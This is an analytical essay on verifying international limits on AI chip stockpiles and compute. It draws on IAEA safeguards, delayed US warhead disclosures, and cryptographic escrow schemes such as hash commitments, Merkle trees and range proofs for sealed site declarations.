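Inspectors need to learn of a violation early enough for other governments to respond. The IAEA faces this problem with nuclear material, because a government might divert plutonium and finish a bomb before anyone notices. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, citing the agency's glossary, says that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. In estimating conversion time, the IAEA assumes the state has already built the secret facilities, tested its methods with substitute materials and made the non-nuclear parts.

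The agency bases its timeliness goals on these estimates. It normally aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in used reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The goals match the estimates only loosely. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, so even a one-month goal could be too slow.

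IAEA inspections have a quantity goal as well as a timeliness goal. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, notes that inspectors check whether roughly a bomb's worth of material has gone missing over a longer period, usually a year. In practice the IAEA gives this quantity goal more weight. It may accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

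In computing, the time a violation takes depends heavily on what the state already has.

| Violation | Possible duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new campus | About 20 months | Huawei's first building at Horinger, from land clearing to operation |
| Doubling an existing site | Under 6 months | Colossus 1, from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Installing newly bought chips in a finished building | A few weeks to 3 months | The cloud company CoreWeave's installation times in 2025 |
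| Training with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 90 days | 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed |
| Training past 10²⁴ operations | About 3 days | 10,000 H100s at the same share of their rated speed |

Satellites can reveal a new campus long before it opens, so declaring it late does less harm. A delay matters most when a company fills a finished building with chips, because satellites are of little help in detecting that.

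If inspectors depend on declarations alone, the longest they can wait for evidence of a violation is

longest wait = time between declarations + delay.

Under a cap of 15 million H100-equivalents, a leader that declares 12 million but secretly keeps growing 2.5-fold a year would pass the cap in under three months. If it makes annual declarations and releases them six months late, inspectors could wait 18 months for the next figure. That figure would be 30 million, but the leader would already have about 47 million. With quarterly declarations released after three weeks, inspectors would see a figure of 15.1 million when the leader had about 15.9 million. They would therefore learn of the breach while it was still small, provided the leader declared honestly.

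A government planning to break the cap would probably lie, and inspectors would then also need time to compare its figures with other evidence. Evidence of smuggling has taken much longer than a few months to reach the public. Customs records for 2024 and 2025 show that China imported $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* dates its analysis of this mismatch to September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipments. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

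For a halt on training, the IAEA's assumption would mean treating the hidden site as already built and the code as already tested. Only the training run, which might take three days, would remain. Even weekly declarations could come too late, so inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously. A longer delay is tolerable only if inspectors are confident that there are no hidden sites and that they would notice if someone moved chips out of a declared one.

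### American figures for nuclear warheads

For much of the past three decades, the United States has published the size of its nuclear stockpile late and irregularly. In 1994 the Department of Energy released figures going back to 1945, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*. In 2010 the Obama administration declassified the rest of the stockpile's history. The latest figure it released was 5,113 warheads, as of 30 September 2009. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that his own estimate had been off by only 87.

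| Release | Date of the newest figure | Warheads | Age of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | September 2009 | 5,113 | 7 months |
| March 2018 | September 2017 | 3,822 | 6 months |
| October 2021 | September 2020 | 3,750 | 12 months |
| July 2024 | September 2023 | 3,748 | 10 months |

After the 2018 release, the Trump administration refused to publish new figures for three years. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, turned down requests in 2023 and 2024, and then released the figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* argues that the later release suggests those refusals may not have been justified.

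Because of these interruptions, some figures came out much later than the table suggests. The September 2018 figure came out only in October 2021, and the September 2021 figure only in July 2024. The stockpile grew slightly in 2019 and 2022, and the government at first withheld the figures for both years, though this doesn't show that it was hiding the increases. Officials can extend a voluntary delay whenever a figure is awkward, which is another reason for a computing agreement to set deadlines.

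Recent figures for the US nuclear stockpile remained nearly accurate despite the delay in releasing them because the stockpile was barely changing. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), from NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, gives totals for 2020 and 2023 that differ by only two warheads. Delay mattered more when the stockpile was changing fast. It fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, so a year-old figure would have been 39 percent too high. If AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, a three-year-old total would show about 6 percent of present capacity.

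Kristensen expected the 2010 release to put significant pressure on other nuclear powers. Britain announced within weeks that it would keep no more than 225 warheads. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and said it would no longer publish the size of its operational stockpile. Russia and China, the two countries that mattered most to Washington, have never published their totals. The American example therefore had at most a limited and temporary effect.

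### Late for the public or late for inspectors

The delay in publishing stockpile figures did not weaken verification of New START, because Russia separately received current data on the weapons the treaty limited. Two governments could likewise exchange current computing figures and publish them a year later. The delay would hide companies' recent growth from competitors, which would protect fast-growing companies most. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a year-old public list would show about a quarter of its current capacity. Some companies may not want this protection, since OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers.

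Delaying publication does not address what the two governments fear from each other. To keep recent figures from its rival too, each government could send them promptly to an inspecting body and let the rival see them a year later. The rival would then depend on the inspectors to report a breach at once. Such a report would reveal some of what the delay was meant to hide, as does a report that a state has crossed the edge of a band.

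If the inspectors themselves get late figures, they can no longer check a site by counting its chips. Suppose they receive a year-old figure of 30,000 chips for Site 17 and find 75,000 when they arrive. The operator says it has installed 45,000 since the figure was recorded, which may be true. To check that claim, the inspectors would need records of every delivery and removal since then, and those records would amount to a current declaration.

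The government would also have time to adjust its figures to match what its rival believed. If the leader's analysts published an estimate of 1.3 million units for June, a follower that had 1.5 million could wait and declare 1.3 million for that date. A sealed declaration would prevent this by fixing the figure in June, even if nobody opened it until later.

Some delay does give officials time to get their numbers right. China's industry ministry announced its June 2026 total on 20 July, less than three weeks after the end of the month. In August the head of another Chinese body, the National Institute of Data Development, gave a figure for the same date that was about 10 percent higher, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That difference equals about five weeks of growth if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. An agreement could require a provisional figure within weeks and a corrected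 one some months later, as statistical offices do with economic data. Inspectors could start checking the provisional figure at once, and a large correction would give them a reason to ask questions.

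## Site lists sealed at the outset and opened in stages

With a delayed declaration, the rival eventually learns everything. A government could instead commit to a full site list on one date and decide later, site by site, how much of it the rival may read. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a scheme, designed for North Korea.

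American plans for North Korea's nuclear disarmament asked it to begin by declaring its nuclear facilities, its nuclear materials, and the location, type and status of every weapon. If the talks then collapsed, the declaration would give the United States a list of targets. But without a declaration, American officials could hardly judge whether the country was disarming. Under one scheme, North Korea would first hand over a short string of characters that committed it to a complete list, then reveal the list piece by piece as the talks progressed.

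### Sealing one entry

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the text.

Suppose the follower writes an entry listing Site 17's location and a count of 30,000 H100s, and publishes only the entry's hash. When the follower later shows the leader the entry, the leader hashes the text and compares the result with the published hash. If the follower had changed 30,000 to 20,000 in the meantime, the two hashes would differ.

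The leader could try to guess the entry. With 8 million possible locations and 1,000 plausible chip counts for each, it would have 8 billion texts to try, and a fast graphics card can compute about 20 billion hashes a second. To prevent this, the follower adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keeps that number secret until it opens the entry. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

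Cryptographers call this a commitment. It hides the entry from the leader and binds the follower to it. To cheat, the follower would have to prepare two versions with the same hash. With SHA-256, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some 500 billion years on a billion graphics cards.

Hash functions can turn out to be weaker than expected. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), an American study of how to verify limits on warheads, used SHA-1 as its example for sealed declarations. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method could have let a government prepare two versions of a new declaration with the same hash. It would not have let a government rewrite an old declaration, because matching an existing hash is much harder than creating a new pair.

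Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the seal stays secure as long as any one of them is secure. Each government could then contribute a function it trusts. The United States and China, for example, might combine SHA-256 with SM3, a Chinese standard.

An entry can also have layers that the government opens at different times. The outer layer for Site 17 might give the address and the hash of an inner layer, which lists the number, types and serial numbers of the site's chips. The follower could then reveal the address a year before it revealed the chips.

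### One seal for a whole country

If the follower published 50 separate hashes, the leader could count its sites, but the follower could not prove that a particular place was not on the list. Philippe and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the map and seal an entry for every square, including the empty ones. They join the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

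Take a map with four squares, A to D. The follower hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, and then computes

left = hash(a, b)

right = hash(c, d)

root = hash(left, right).

The declaring state publishes only the root. To open square D, it shows the leader the entry for D with its random number, along with c and left. The leader hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d to get right, and then combines left and right. If the result equals the published root, the entry for D was in the declaration from the start. The leader learns nothing about A, B or C, because c and left are only hashes.

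The grid for North Korea has squares of one minute of latitude by one minute of longitude, or roughly 1.9 by 1.4 kilometers, which is the precision that existing arms control treaties require for coordinates. It covers 6 degrees of latitude and 7 of longitude, so it has 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 squares. Each square has an 18-digit binary key, and each digit gives the direction to take at one fork in the tree. Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to declare about 100 to 200 sites, so almost all the entries would mark a square as empty.

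They did not work out the size for China. A grid running from 18 to 54 degrees north and 73 to 135 degrees east would cover the mainland and Hainan but not the southern islands that China claims.

| | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, in degrees | 6 by 7 | 36 by 62 |
| Map squares | 151,200 | 8,035,200 |
| Length of each key | 18 bits | 24 bits |
| Hashes needed to open one square | 18 | 24 |
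| Size of those hashes | 576 bytes | 768 bytes |

The Chinese tree would hold up to 16.8 million entries and take up about a gigabyte, so an ordinary laptop could handle it. The follower would still publish only one 64-character root.

An industrial park might have several data centers in one map square, and a large campus might extend over two squares. The agreement would need a rule for these cases, such as a separate entry for each building within a square.

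### Opening a site and challenging a suspicion

Philippe and colleagues describe how North Korea could use the scheme during a freeze. The country would seal a list of all its production, storage and deployment sites, with the inventory of each, and agree not to move weapons between them. Satellites could watch for movement. North Korea would then open one entry at a time, and American inspectors would visit the site and check it against the entry.

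In computing, the follower would open both layers of the entry for Site 17, and inspectors would count the chips there. The follower would have sealed that entry before anyone chose which site to inspect, so the serial numbers of chips borrowed from another site would not match it. Inspectors could therefore detect borrowed chips without opening any other entry.

The leader could also challenge a place it suspected. If its satellites photographed an unfamiliar building with large cooling units, the leader would name the coordinates, and the follower would have to open the outer layer for that square. If the follower had listed a site there, the leader would wait for a later inspection to check the figures. If the follower had declared the square empty, it would have to let inspectors in to show that the building contained no AI chips.

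If inspectors find AI chips at an unlisted site, the follower can't add the site to the list it has already sealed. But it could claim that it installed the chips after sealing that list, so it would have to seal a new list regularly. Philippe and colleagues propose that the government sign each new seal together with a hash of the previous one. This links the seals in a chain, so nobody can replace an old list unnoticed.

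Cryptography cannot force a government to open an entry. The National Research Council compares a sealed declaration to a bid in a sealed envelope that can be opened only with the bidder's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that other states could take refusal as a sign of a more serious violation.

A challenge reveals what the leader's satellites or spies have noticed, and it may require the follower to confirm the location of a site. The agreement would need to limit the number of challenges, or the leader could keep asking until it had the whole map. Random challenges would achieve almost nothing, because with 50 sites in 8 million squares only one guess in 160,000 would hit a site.

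The follower could try to defeat the challenges by listing thousands of empty squares as small sites. Almost any suspicious building would then be on the list, and the leader would have to wait for an inspection to learn more. To prevent this, the follower could declare how many sites it has and prove that its sealed entries add up to that number.

The follower also has to decide what to leave out before it knows what the leader has found. Suppose the follower has 51 sites, the leader has already located 20 of them, and the follower omits one at random. The chance that the leader knows about the omitted site is 39 percent. A careful government would omit its least visible site, which would lower the risk but limit how much it could hide.

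### What ten opened entries prove

While most of the list is closed, the seal proves only that the entries have not changed. They may have been false from the beginning. The leader can test this by opening a random sample.

Suppose 5 of the follower's 50 entries are false and the leader opens 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are true is

(45 ÷ 50) × (44 ÷ 49) × … × (36 ÷ 41) = 0.31.

The leader therefore has a 69 percent chance of opening at least one false entry, but it will catch the follower only if inspectors recognize the entry as false when they visit.

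| False entries among 50 | 5 opened | 10 opened | 20 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| 5 | 42 percent | 69 percent | 93 percent |
| 10 | 69 percent | 92 percent | over 99 percent |

The number of entries opened matters more than their share of the list. If 12 of the leader's 120 entries are false, the follower has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one by opening 10, almost the same as in the example with 50 sites. With New START's quota of 18 inspections a year, the chance of finding a false entry would be 90 percent on the follower's list and 87 percent on the leader's, provided all 18 sites were chosen at random.

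Even a sample with no false entries leaves some doubt. The National Research Council shows how to combine the result with what the inspecting state believed beforehand. If the leader's analysts thought there was a 30 percent chance that the follower had falsified five entries, finding ten sampled entries accurate should lower that to about 12 percent.

One large lie is harder to catch than several small ones. If the follower understates a single site by 300,000 H100-equivalents, the leader has only a 20 percent chance of opening that entry among the first ten. Inspectors could improve the odds by favoring large sites, but they don't know which sites are large while the figures are sealed. The follower could tell them by declaring a capacity band for each entry.

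The map tree is a poor basis for random draws because nearly every square is empty. The follower could instead seal a second list that contains only its sites, numbered from 1 to 50, with the map square in each entry. The length of this list would reveal how many sites the follower has. The National Research Council suggests adding blank entries to a similar list to hide the number of weapons, but blanks weaken the test. With 50 blanks among 100 entries, the chance of catching at least one of the five false entries in ten draws falls from 69 to 42 percent.

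Sampling fails if the follower chooses the order, because it can open its 45 true entries first and the leader will find nothing wrong until the 46th. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random choice would give the United States more confidence, but expect that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. If the two sides compromise, with the follower choosing five entries and a lottery choosing five of the rest, the chance of finding a false one is 46 percent. That chance drops to zero if the follower may keep five sites of its choice closed, since it can choose the false ones.

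Even a fair lottery tests only whether the entries are correct, not whether the list is complete. Opening all 50 entries would not reveal a 51st site that the state had left off the list. Chip accounting might show that some chips were missing, but not where they were.

### Searching a whole zone

Around 1960, Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a form of sampling that can also test whether a declaration is complete. Under his zonal inspection, a country divides its territory into zones and declares what each contains. Others then choose a zone, and inspectors search all of it, including places not on any list.

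Suppose the follower has 20 zones and has hidden a site in each of five. If inspectors search three zones at random, they have a 60 percent chance of choosing at least one with a hidden site. If the follower has hidden only one site, the chance is 15 percent. Inspectors also have to find the site once they are in the right zone.

Governments took the idea seriously for a time. Hansard (1962), the parliamentary record, shows that on 11 April 1962 a British minister told Parliament that his government saw considerable promise in inspection by sampling and that the United States was ready to present detailed plans. The Soviet delegation had shown no interest. The United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) records that a week later the United States submitted an outline treaty on general disarmament in Geneva. The treaty offered zonal inspection as one possible method.

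An American government panel, the Inspection Study Group, examined the practical problems that year. Most of the inspectors would have to watch roads and railways so that nobody could move weapons out of the chosen zone. The panel found it impractical to guard every zone's borders at once, so it suggested guarding only the chosen zone's borders and stopping outgoing traffic for a few hours while aircraft checked. It also warned that a government might draw the zones to its own advantage.

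AI chips would create the same border problem, because trucks could take them out of a zone before the inspectors arrived. The building, the cooling equipment and the power lines would remain as evidence. But if China were divided into 20 equal zones, each would be about a third larger than Germany. Inspectors could find large data centers in such an area but could easily miss one the size of a shipping container.

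The map tree would suit zonal inspection, because each branch covers one part of the country. In the Chinese grid, all squares whose keys begin with the same five digits form a north-south strip about two degrees wide, and 30 such strips cover the country. If the follower opened one branch, the leader would see every listed site in that strip and know that the follower had declared the rest of it empty. Inspectors could then search the supposedly empty squares.

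### Making the sealed figures add up

The follower could publish a total of 1.5 million units alongside the root, but nothing in the scheme so far connects that total to the sealed entries. A Merkle sum tree would connect them, because every fork in it stores the sum of the figures below it as well as a hash. Cryptocurrency exchanges have used these trees to prove how much they owe their customers.

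A simple sum tree reveals too much about other sites. Suppose four sites have 30,000, 50,000, 20,000 and 400,000 units. The left branch stores the total for the first two sites, 80,000, the right branch stores the total for the last two, 420,000, and the root stores 500,000. To prove the figure for the first site, the follower has to show the second site's 50,000 and the right branch's 420,000.

The follower can avoid this by using commitments that can be added while they are closed. A Pedersen commitment seals a figure x with a random number r as

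C(x, r) = gˣ × hʳ,

where g and h are fixed public values and the multiplication follows special rules that make it hard to reverse. Multiplying two commitments adds the figures inside them:

C(x₁, r₁) × C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂).

The leader multiplies all 50 commitments. The follower reveals the total and the sum of the random numbers, and the leader checks that they match the product. The leader then knows that the sealed figures add up to 1.5 million but does not know any individual figure.

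The follower could still cheat by sealing a negative figure. If it had 1.8 million units, it could add an imaginary site with minus 300,000 and bring its total down to 1.5 million. To rule this out, it would have to attach a range proof to each entry, a calculation that lets the leader verify that the sealed figure lies between, say, 0 and 5 million without learning anything else about it.

Range proofs would also let a state declare a band instead of an exact total, or show that it complied with a limit. The follower could prove that its total lay between 1 and 3 million units, and the leader could prove that its total was under a cap of 15 million, without either revealing the exact figure. Either could also prove that none of its sites exceeded 200,000 units. A state could prove how many sites it had by sealing a 1 for every map square with a site and a 0 for every other square, then opening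 only the sum.

Using sum trees and range proofs for declarations of computing capacity is an extrapolation from cryptography and arms control. The scheme for North Korea does not include sealed totals. A closer precedent is Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a country moved, inspected or dismantled a warhead, it would add a new commitment to the warhead's chain and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof might show that the warhead had not gone to a forbidden location. A range proof is a simpler zero-knowledge proof.

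The figures can be false even if the sum is correct. If the follower declares 1.5 million units but has 1.8 million, it must have falsified at least one entry or left a site off the list. The leader might discover a false entry by sampling and a missing site through a challenge.

### From sealed stockpiles to prototypes

In 1995 the United States proposed that it and Russia confidentially exchange data on their stockpiles of warheads and nuclear material. Russia declined to discuss the draft. Ten years later, the National Research Council said that governments would exchange detailed data only if they trusted each other, but they needed the data to build that trust. It recommended sealed declarations because governments could begin exchanging them early and open them years later.

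*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) adds that old seals would let a state prove a particular warhead's history. It also suggests that inspectors could check compliance with limits by comparing opened entries with the weapons at a site, without tagging the weapons.

The code for Perry and Zhukov's system is public, and it combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to rely on the other's. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

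In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig (2025) show how a state could use seals even if no other government took part. They call this demonstrative verification. In their example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep at least 200 empty. It publishes a list of all the silos and seals a separate list of the 200 empty ones.

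Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two entries from the sealed list. The University of Chile runs one such source, whose inputs include earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. The state opens both entries, and another random draw picks one of the two silos for a demonstration the next day, which is too soon to remove a missile unnoticed. The state could leave the silo's cover open for commercial satellites to photograph, or show the empty silo in a live video. After ten years, the demonstrations would have revealed the locations of only 20 empty silos.

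Suppose the state has 150 missiles in its silos, so that 50 entries on the sealed list are false. Each demonstration has a 25 percent chance of selecting a silo with a missile, and four demonstrations have a 68 percent chance of selecting at least one. But if the state instead listed 50 of its 150 empty silos twice, every demonstration would show an empty silo. Patton and Podvig draw two entries each time, partly to catch such duplicates, but they acknowledge that the chance of catching one is small. In this example it is about 1 in 400 each time. The state could rule out duplicates by sealing one entry for each of the 300 silos, with a 1 for empty and a 0 for occupied, and proving that the entries add up to at least 200.

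Their worked example also uses random numbers of only ten digits. A graphics card could try every ten-digit number in a few minutes, so a real list would need much longer ones.

A government that had agreed to a halt could adapt the method by sealing a list of data centers it had shut down. A lottery would choose one, and satellites could check that its cooling fans had stopped. A small cluster could still run inside with little cooling, so stopped fans would be weaker evidence than an open silo.

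None of these works describes a state that has sealed a declaration under an agreement. Patton and Podvig outline field experiments but report no results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists cryptographic escrow in a glossary of useful concepts.

### What a seal protects when buildings can't move

Unlike North Korea with some of its missiles, the follower could not move Site 17 after opening its entry. Even at the start, the seal hides little about the largest sites, because satellites can already find them.

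Sealing is more useful for protecting information about what is inside the buildings than for hiding their addresses. The two governments could disclose the addresses of large sites and seal only the number and types of chips and how they are connected. The leader would then not reveal which of its sites was the most valuable target, and the follower would not reveal its smuggled chips until inspectors visited. For small sites, which satellites may miss, the governments could seal the addresses as well.

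How much a sealed list protects depends on how long the agreement lasts. If the agreement collapsed after ten inspections in each country, the leader would know the details of a fifth of the follower's sites, and the follower would know those of a twelfth of the leader's. With an ordinary site list, each would know about all of the other's sites. But if inspections continued for years, both would open most of their entries.

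Sealed lists could also be useful before any agreement. Inspectors who want to check a national total need a reliable figure for the chips a country already has. If both governments sealed their site lists now, a later agreement could require them to open the old lists, and inspectors could compare them with sales records from the same period. Each government would have to publish a single root on a fixed date, because otherwise it could seal several lists with different figures and later open whichever suited it.

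Sealing a list would also make it more valuable to spies. Officials have to keep a readable copy, with all the random numbers, to open the entries later. A spy who stole that copy could confirm it was real by hashing it and comparing the result with the published root, a check that an ordinary list doesn't allow. The government could reduce the risk by dividing the readable copy among several offices, so that no single theft would reveal every site.
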